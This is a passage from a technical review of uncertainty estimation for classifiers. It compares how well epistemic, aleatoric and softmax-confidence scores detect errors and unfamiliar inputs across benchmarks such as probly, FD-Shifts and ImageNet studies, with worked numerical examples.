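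These experiments use averages over whole data sets, while a failure detector has to rank individual inputs. An estimator could pass both epistemic tests by giving every image the same epistemic score and lowering that score whenever the training set grew, but its failure AUROC would be 0.5. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good result for a data set does not guarantee a good result for each input.

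### Estimates compared with a known truth

Simulated data let researchers check the estimates at each input. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs from 13 real regression data sets and generated the targets from a known prior over functions and known noise. They could then compute which functions remain plausible given the training data, without relying on the estimators under test.

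Their standard is posterior risk, the loss that a predictor should expect when averaged over all these plausible functions. For squared error, it has three parts:

$$\text{risk} = \underbrace{\text{noise variance}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the plausible values} + (\text{prediction}-\text{their mean})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose the true value at some input is equally likely to be 10 or 14, the noise variance is 1, and a network predicts 15. The plausible values have a variance of 4 around their mean of 12, and the squared distance from the prediction to that mean is 9. Epistemic uncertainty is the sum of these, 13, and adding the noise variance gives a total of 14. If every member of an ensemble predicted 15, the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

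Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 variants of the data. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the variance of the plausible values than with the full epistemic uncertainty. The methods therefore tended to miss systematic errors in their predictions, which are the errors most likely to go unnoticed.

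The two estimates were much less correlated than on ImageNet. The last two columns show how far their correlation exceeded that of the true quantities, for two definitions of epistemic uncertainty:

| Method | Correlation between the estimates | Excess, variance only | Excess, full epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
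| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

On average, the true noise and the variance of the plausible values had a correlation of 0.42, so most of the correlation between the estimates was legitimate by that definition. But the result may not apply to classification, because a regression network can have separate outputs for the mean and the noise, while a classifier's two estimates come from the same class probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that this shared origin makes the estimates correlate.

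### Measuring regret with repeated labels

For classifiers, repeated human labels can replace a simulated truth. Paplhám and colleagues treat the fraction of an image's human labels that fall in each class as the true probability of that class. They can then compute the regret, which is the model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction.

Regret depends on the loss. If 90 percent of people call an image a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the regret is zero, because the model chose the most likely class. The choice of loss also affects which methods look best. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of methods by regret under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

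The annotators' label shares are an imperfect ground truth because fifty labels give only a rough estimate of a probability, and all the annotators may misread an image in the same way. Regret measures the model's whole shortfall from the best predictor, which can come from an unsuitable architecture as well as a lack of data.

### Which uncertainty to threshold

The best score to threshold depends on whether the operator wants to limit all errors or only avoidable ones. For the second goal, *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) introduced a predictor that abstains when its expected regret is too high. Paplhám and colleagues combine the two goals by looking for the rule that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss and average regret of the accepted predictions within separate limits.

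Let $A$ be the loss of the best possible predictor at an input and $E$ the model's regret there, so the model's expected loss is $A+E$. Accepting an input uses up some of both limits. If $\mu$ is the price of using the loss limit and $\nu$ the price of using the regret limit, accepting it costs $\mu(A+E)+\nu E$. The optimal rule accepts every input whose cost is below a threshold. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the score in their theorem:

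$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mu+\nu}{2\mu+\nu}$$

If only the limit on loss matters, $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, so the operator should threshold total uncertainty. If only regret matters, $\mu=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so the operator should threshold epistemic uncertainty. When both matter, the epistemic part gets more weight than the aleatoric part.

Suppose a system can send only one of two groups of images for review:

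| Group | Network's error rate | Best possible error rate | Avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar lesion type | 30% | 2% | 28% |

The system should send the ambiguous images if the goal is to minimise errors among accepted predictions, and the unfamiliar lesions if the goal is to minimise avoidable errors. The choice switches when $\lambda$ rises above about 0.58.

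The theorem uses the true values of $A$ and $E$, which an operator does not have. Adding two poor estimates with the right weights can still give a poor ranking.

### Evaluation tasks that disagree

Paplhám and colleagues evaluated the epistemic estimates of fourteen methods on several tasks and compared the resulting rankings. Besides CIFAR-10H, they used DCIC, a group of image collections, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several age guesses each. One task was active learning, which uses these estimates to choose which new examples people should label. The table gives rank correlations between tasks, with separate values for similar and very different OOD images where both are available. The DCIC figures are medians over the five collections with stable regret rankings.

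| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret in two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at OOD detection therefore barely predicts how well it finds avoidable error. This is probably not due to chance, since the regret rankings hardly changed between training runs.

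The ranking of methods can also depend on which OOD detection task is used. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. When they used all the red wines, most of which were far from the training data, the ranking of methods closely matched the one based on true epistemic uncertainty. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the rankings no longer matched. Deep ensembles were then the best detectors, although two other methods had estimated epistemic uncertainty on white wines far more accurately.

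The correlation of 0.96 between regret and selective prediction comes from the data, not from a strength of the epistemic scores. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69 percent of the expected loss, and the two ranked the images almost identically (correlation 0.99), so a score that finds one must also find the other. Training networks on the full distribution of human labels instead of single labels reduced the share of regret and could separate the two tasks. On Treeversity#6, a DCIC collection, the correlation between the two rankings of methods fell from 0.98 to 0.25.

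Only data sets where loss and regret differ can show whether two separate estimates are useful. Paplhám and colleagues found two clear cases, Treeversity#6 and Pig. They measured how far each method's best results fell short of the optimal trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret. A gap of 0 is optimal, and a gap of 1 is no better than random.

Combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, rather than using the better one alone, reduced the median gap by only 4 percent on Pig, to 0.40, and 9 percent on Treeversity#6, to 0.28. These gains are optimistic because the weights and thresholds were chosen on the test images. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty could have helped on both collections, but current estimates were too inaccurate to provide much of the benefit.

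### Testing whether the spread is calibrated

An epistemic estimate can also be checked by testing whether the sampled predictions vary by the right amount. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes such a test for two-class problems. It groups the inputs for which the samples give the same set of predictions. The model is epistemically calibrated if, within each group, the variance of those predictions equals their average squared distance from the actual frequency of the positive class.

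Suppose two networks predict 0.6 and 0.8 for a group of inputs, so their predictions have a variance of 0.01. If 70 percent of the group is positive, the average squared distance between the predictions and the true rate is also 0.01, and the model passes. If 90 percent is positive, that average is 0.05, so the variance is too small for the size of the error.

Hoarau proves that if a model passes this test everywhere, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the average prediction. Thresholding the confidence of the average prediction is then already optimal for failure detection. The spread, used as an epistemic score, can therefore improve on this detector only if the averaged probabilities are miscalibrated in a way that the spread reveals.

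Networks can pass the test without distinguishing between inputs. For example, if 10 percent of inputs are positive and every network always predicts 0.1, the variance and the squared distance are both zero. The test is also hard to run with many networks, because few inputs then share the same set of predictions, so similar sets have to be grouped together. On CIFAR-10, converted into ten two-class problems, Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that drops individual weights were among the best calibrated methods, but that result concerns the size of the spread, not how well it ranks errors.

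### When an operator needs the separation

An operator who wants to catch any error does not need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly says that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter if the agent has to make a prediction anyway.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters when the response to an alarm depends on its cause. In an example from De Jong and colleagues, a person or a better model could help with an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, while only a new picture would help with an object hidden from view. In the earlier table, handing 100 images of the unfamiliar lesion type to the best possible predictor would prevent 28 errors on average, whereas handing over 100 ambiguous images would prevent none.

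However, a human reviewer may have information that the model lacks. A doctor who can order a biopsy could avoid some errors on the ambiguous images, but a rule based on the model's epistemic uncertainty would not send those images to the doctor. De Jong and colleagues warn about this problem and advise against using separated uncertainties in high-stakes settings without testing them there.

The other common reason to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to decide which new data to collect, since more labels cannot remove noise. But selecting data by even a perfect measure of the model's current regret may work poorly. When Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to select images for labelling on DCIC, the retrained networks were about as accurate as with random selection, or less accurate. Standard scores such as predictive entropy generally did better. On APPA-REAL, the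 true regret beat random selection by 2.8 or 7.5 percent, depending on the type of training labels.

Regret can be a poor guide to which inputs to label because it measures the error at one input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions on other inputs. A lesion unlike any other may have very high regret, but labelling it would help with few future patients. Mutual information adds a further source of error because, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out, it only estimates how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, and this estimate can be far off. The paper recommends deriving the uncertainty measure from the decision to be made and the loss from getting it wrong.

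## How the estimators compare with softmax confidence

Softmax confidence needs no extra computation, so an epistemic estimator has to catch more errors to justify the computation it adds. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues used their probly package to compare 23 uncertainty methods. Each model abstained on its most uncertain test images, as ranked by total uncertainty where the method provides it. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is one minus AURC. They also used AUROC to measure how well each method's epistemic score separated ordinary test images from very different ones, such as close-ups of textures (far OOD). The table gives averages over three runs, and higher is better in every column.

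| Method | Accuracy-rejection area, ImageNet | Accuracy-rejection area, CIFAR-10 | Far OOD, ImageNet | Far OOD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| Mean-field network | 0.930 | 0.982 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.798 | 0.935 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
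| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.901 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.987 | 0.743 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.564 | 0.887 |

The ensemble had the largest area on both data sets. On ImageNet, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 7.3 percent for the single network and 6.5 percent for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 0.7 and 0.3 percent. DDU did slightly better than the single network on both data sets, but its score for this task was the entropy of its softmax output, so the comparison does not test the feature densities that distinguish DDU from an ordinary classifier.

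The mean-field network beat the single network on ImageNet but had the lowest area in the table on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, its weights started at pretrained values with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it began as a slightly perturbed copy of a good classifier.

All the ImageNet networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the ensemble's ten members differed only through randomness in fine-tuning. Networks with a common starting point tend to share errors, so an ensemble of ten separately trained networks could probably do better. Hofman and colleagues took most settings from the papers that introduced each method. Their dropout rate was 0.5, twice the rate that worked best on the brain scans described earlier, so dropout might have done better with tuning.

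### Accuracy, ranking and the choice of score

A more accurate classifier can raise the accuracy-rejection area without a better uncertainty score. If the single network was 78.5 percent accurate on ImageNet, like a similar ResNet-50 that Mucsányi and colleagues trained, random scores would give an area of 0.785 and a perfect ranking would give 0.975. The network's actual area, 0.927, is about three quarters of the way between those limits. An ensemble with 80.4 percent accuracy would have an area of 0.935 if it were also three quarters of the way between its own limits. A gain of two points in accuracy could therefore explain the ensemble's whole advantage. In the experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, combining ten separately trained networks raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

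The formula for the score can matter as much as the estimator. Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and predictions but three different measures of total uncertainty. The table compares the entropy of the averaged prediction, which the main results use, with a measure equivalent to the averaged prediction's softmax confidence. Any difference between the columns comes only from how the two measures rank the predictions. The third measure, based on the Brier score, gave an area within 0.002 of the better of these two for every method shown.

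| Method (ImageNet) | Area with entropy | Area with softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Mean-field network | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| Ten heads on one backbone | 0.902 | 0.925 |

The area in the last row changes by 0.023 depending on the measure, almost three times the ensemble's advantage over the single network, although Hofman and colleagues call the measures nearly interchangeable for selective prediction. With softmax confidence, the mean-field network falls below the single network's 0.927 and the Laplace approximation recovers more than half of its deficit. The ensemble stays ahead with either measure. The comparison covers only methods that sample several predictions, so it doesn't show how much the single network's area depends on the measure.

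Temperature scaling also suggests that small differences in this benchmark need careful interpretation. It cannot change the predicted class, yet the area on ImageNet was 0.914 with it and 0.927 without it. If both results come from the same trained networks, rescaling the logits lowered the area by more than the ensemble raised it. The Laplace approximation also changes the scale of the confidences, which may explain part of its low score.

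### Earlier benchmarks

The case for ensembles relies largely on a benchmark of shifted data, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). In it, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared single networks, temperature scaling, dropout, mean-field inference and ensembles of ten networks. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The ensembles were the most accurate on distorted images and the best calibrated at the higher strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit as the distortion increased.

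Ovadia and colleagues judged the methods mainly by accuracy, calibration and the Brier score, none of which separately measures how well a score distinguishes errors from correct predictions. Their closest test of error detection was a plot of accuracy among predictions above each confidence threshold. Ensembles did best on this test when newsgroup posts were mixed with posts on topics absent from training. But fewer predictions pass the same threshold when a method assigns lower confidence, so the plot does not compare the methods at equal coverage.

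Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensembles did better only because they had more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. Abe and colleagues later matched an ensemble with one wider network, but they chose networks that performed equally well, while Ovadia and colleagues only doubled the width. The two results could both hold if a single network has to be much more than twice as wide to match an ensemble.

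Three years later, Jaeger and colleagues measured failure detection directly in a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which covers six image collections and several kinds of shift: corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and classes absent from training. They found that none of the specialised methods beat softmax confidence across this range.

The benchmark included Monte Carlo dropout with five scores, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers, another learned confidence score and the Mahalanobis distance. It left out deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation, mean-field inference and evidential networks, so it provides little evidence about most of the estimators in the probly table.

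Their "softmax baselines" also include the softmax confidence of predictions averaged over 50 dropout passes. For conventional image networks, this was usually better than the softmax confidence of a single pass. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better:

| Test images | Single pass, softmax confidence | Dropout average, softmax confidence | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
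| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 282 |
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 151 | 164 |

In every row, thresholding the averaged prediction detected errors better than thresholding mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes. This was true even on shifted images, where epistemic uncertainty should matter most. Part of the improvement comes from training with dropout, which also made the classifiers more accurate.

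The benefit of dropout averaging did not extend to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a transformer's AURC was 9.8 with ordinary softmax confidence and 18.2 with dropout averaging. On the shifted tissue slides, the AURC rose from 62.5 to 304 with dropout averaging.

Results were similar on medical images for a wider set of estimators. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included softmax confidence, dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, ensembles of three networks, and scores computed from internal features. None consistently beat softmax confidence. Repeating the comparison for most of the scores with two other network designs gave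 the same result.

This study is useful because it separates the quality of the confidence score from the accuracy of the classifier. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every model with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the dropout scores, so the softmax baseline had the same regularisation. They also used failure AUROC, which does not rise simply because an ensemble makes fewer errors. This matters because ensembling cut the error rate from 9.8 to 7.9 percent on abdominal CT slices, although it barely changed the rate on breast ultrasound, from 26.0 to 25.8 percent.

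Softmax confidence had a failure AUROC above 0.75 on all six collections, but it still missed a large share of errors on most of them, even at a threshold that flagged 20 percent of correct predictions.

### Ranking errors on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues later tested 18 methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks, which FD-Shifts left out. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained each method for 50 passes through the data and averaged the results over five random seeds. For methods that sample several predictions, they tried 14 ways of combining the samples into one score and used the best. Using the best score should help the elaborate methods, but most still had a failure AUROC within 0.014 of the single network's.

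Under the AUGRC formula given earlier, a gain of 0.014 in failure AUROC makes little difference. If the single network has an accuracy of 78.5 percent and a failure AUROC of 0.86, it would accept 467 errors per 10,000 images, averaged over all levels of coverage. Raising the failure AUROC to 0.874 would reduce that to about 444, as would raising accuracy by 0.8 percentage points instead.

The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling ranked errors about as well as the single network but had much lower calibration error. Both use held-out data to adjust confidence levels.

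### Conflicting verdicts on evidential networks

The evidential network and the Posterior Network had considerably higher failure AUROC than the other methods in this test, but both scored below the single network in the probly benchmark. Most of this conflict comes from the metrics. When Mucsányi and colleagues switched to the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which also counts the classifier's accuracy, both evidential methods lost their advantage because they made more errors. The two benchmarks agree when they use the same type of metric.

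Mucsányi and colleagues also compared evidential networks with other methods at similar accuracy, and the evidential networks' advantage in failure AUROC disappeared. This suggests that their high values reflected a tradeoff between accuracy and failure detection rather than better information about errors.

Accepting lower accuracy for better failure detection usually leaves an operator worse off. The single network assumed above is 78.5 percent accurate and has a failure AUROC of 0.86. An evidential network that is 75 percent accurate would need a failure AUROC of about 0.92 to match the single network's AUGRC.

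The number of classes may explain why evidential networks trail by more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Because every class has a Dirichlet parameter of at least 1, a network with ten classes needs evidence of 80 for one class to give that class a probability of 0.9, and a network with 1,000 classes needs 8,990. Networks that must produce such large numbers may be harder to train, which would be consistent with the large loss of accuracy that Pandey and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

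### Corrupted images

A failure detector is most useful if it keeps working when the classifier starts to fail. As Mucsányi and colleagues increased the corruption of ImageNet test images, accuracy fell below 25 percent, but failure AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by a similar amount, but failure AUROC fell too.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's training photographs are varied enough to cover some of the effects of corruption. If so, the result depends on the training data and may not hold for a hospital with a few thousand scans. In nine of their thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less, so a ranking from small benchmark images is weak evidence about which estimator to choose for another application.

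The number of silent failures can rise even when failure AUROC stays constant. With a failure AUROC of 0.86, AUGRC rises from 0.047 to 0.31 when accuracy falls from 78.5 to 25 percent. At 25 percent accuracy, even if a perfect detector accepted only half of the images, half of the predictions it accepted would be wrong.

Calibration can also get worse while the detector still ranks errors below correct predictions as often as before. On ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated as corruption increased for every method they tried. A threshold chosen to allow 5 percent errors on clean images may then allow many more on corrupted ones.

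### Why softmax confidence works

Softmax confidence probably detects failures well because most errors on ordinary test images lie near a boundary between classes. With two classes, the predicted class changes where both have a probability of 0.5, so inputs close to the boundary have low confidence. These inputs are also the ones that get a wrong label when the learned boundary is slightly off or the image is ambiguous. A single network can therefore flag them without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

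Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 900 of 1,000 test images and 0.6 to the other 100. If these probabilities are correct, it will make about nine errors in the large group and 40 in the small one. Reviewing the small group catches 82 percent of all errors, and the failure AUROC is 0.88. An ensemble would mostly flag the same 100 images. To do much better, it would have to find the nine confident errors or rank the 100 doubtful images more accurately, and ranking them better is impossible if they are truly ambiguous.

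None of the benchmarks measured how far each error was from a class boundary, so this explanation is still partly conjecture. Hofman and colleagues offer a related hypothesis for active learning, where selecting examples to label by total uncertainty usually worked better than selecting them by epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are especially informative. The FD-Shifts results are also consistent with the boundary explanation, since mutual information excludes aleatoric uncertainty and detected errors less well than averaged softmax confidence.

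Overconfidence alone does not worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a calibrated classifier and an overconfident one that ranked the same predictions in the same order. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had a failure AUROC of 0.82.

Real overconfidence can also destroy the order through rounding. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. With two classes, any confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82 percent of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. All these predictions tied for the highest confidence, whether they were right or wrong:

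| Precision of the stored numbers | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.693 |
| 32-bit | 0.859 |
| 64-bit | 0.949 |

The last two rows differ by 0.09, more than six times the 0.014 that separates most methods on ImageNet. A researcher who compares a new estimator with 32-bit softmax confidence may therefore mistake the effect of rounding error for an advantage of the estimator. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or applying temperature scaling, before the softmax.

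Training choices also affect softmax confidence. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains the network to spread 10 percent of the probability evenly over all classes instead of assigning all of it to the labelled class. In the probly benchmark, it tripled AURC on CIFAR-10, from 0.007 to 0.021, and lowered the accuracy-rejection area on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.905. Softmax confidence is a strong baseline only when training preserves its ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones.

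The largest probability can also rank failures worse than chance, as it did in the chest X-ray test by Mahbub and colleagues. It may belong to an obvious finding and provide little information about the other findings.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar input, such as an aeroplane shown to a network trained on cats and dogs, can lie far from any class boundary and so receive high softmax confidence. Confidence also depends on the size of the features. Ignoring the bias terms, doubling every feature entering the last layer doubles the logits, which in this two-class network raises a confidence of 0.88 to 0.98 without any new evidence for the predicted class.

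Ovadia and colleagues saw such errors when they tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters. Most of the methods, not just the single network, made confident, low-entropy predictions. Mean-field inference was less confident on the letters, but it was hard to train on larger problems, and its advantage did not extend to ImageNet.

In the probly benchmark, the ensemble's clearest advantage over the single network on ImageNet was in recognising images very unlike the training images. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.779 for the single network, which means it ranked about 18 percent of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order rather than 22 percent. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble there but did slightly worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's advantage nearly vanished on the harder task of recognising new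 classes that resemble the known ones, as a rare lesion can resemble a common one. There it scored 0.783 and the single network 0.777.

How disagreement is measured also matters more for detecting unfamiliar images than for detecting ordinary errors. Hofman and colleagues applied the credal wrapper to the same ten trained networks. For each class, this method records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its epistemic score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy that a prediction within those ranges could have. On CIFAR-10, using this score raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952, while the accuracy-rejection area stayed at 0.997.

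DDU computes two scores from one network, using softmax entropy to detect ordinary errors and feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues recommend it when an ensemble would take too much compute. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher far-OOD AUROC than the ensemble. On ImageNet, however, its AUROC for detecting new classes similar to the known ones was 0.681, well below the single-network baseline's 0.777.

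### The size and cost of the ensemble's gain

Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single model on ImageNet and about 25 hours to train an ensemble of ten. On CIFAR-10, they needed about 30 minutes and 5 hours. The ensemble also takes about ten times as much computation per prediction. It made 8 fewer errors per 1,000 accepted predictions than the single model on ImageNet and about 4 fewer on CIFAR-10, averaged over all levels of coverage.

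Smaller ensembles are better value. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members on CIFAR-10 and found that five achieved most of the gain.

A better classifier can lower AURC much more than a better uncertainty score can. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced their conventional network with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the AURC of plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The transformer ranked its errors about as well as the conventional network did, and the improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 73 to 92 percent. The transformer did worse on the wildlife photographs (0.086 compared with 0.062), perhaps because they differ too much from its pretraining data. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has reason to test a stronger single network as well as an ensemble.

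### Beyond image classification

Fewer tests use other types of data, and some of them, such as the brain-tumour comparison by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, do not include a single network's softmax confidence. Networks that predict numbers have no softmax confidence, so an ensemble would have to beat the closest equivalent, which is the variance predicted by a single network.

Ovadia and colleagues tested one large data set without images or text, in which the task is to predict whether a user clicks on an online advertisement. It contains 37 million records. They simulated changes over time by replacing categories, such as an advertiser's code, with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of change, but dropout scored better when more than 60 percent of the categories were random. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the unmodified network. These results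 concern the quality of the probabilities, not the ranking of errors.

For language models that write free text, a single softmax confidence is hard to define because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy handles this by generating several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean the same thing and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Hofman and colleagues implemented the method in probly and cut the time to generate 20 answers per question from about 66 seconds to 10, but they did not measure error detection. All the answers come from one model, so if it makes the same mistake every time, the semantic entropy is zero.
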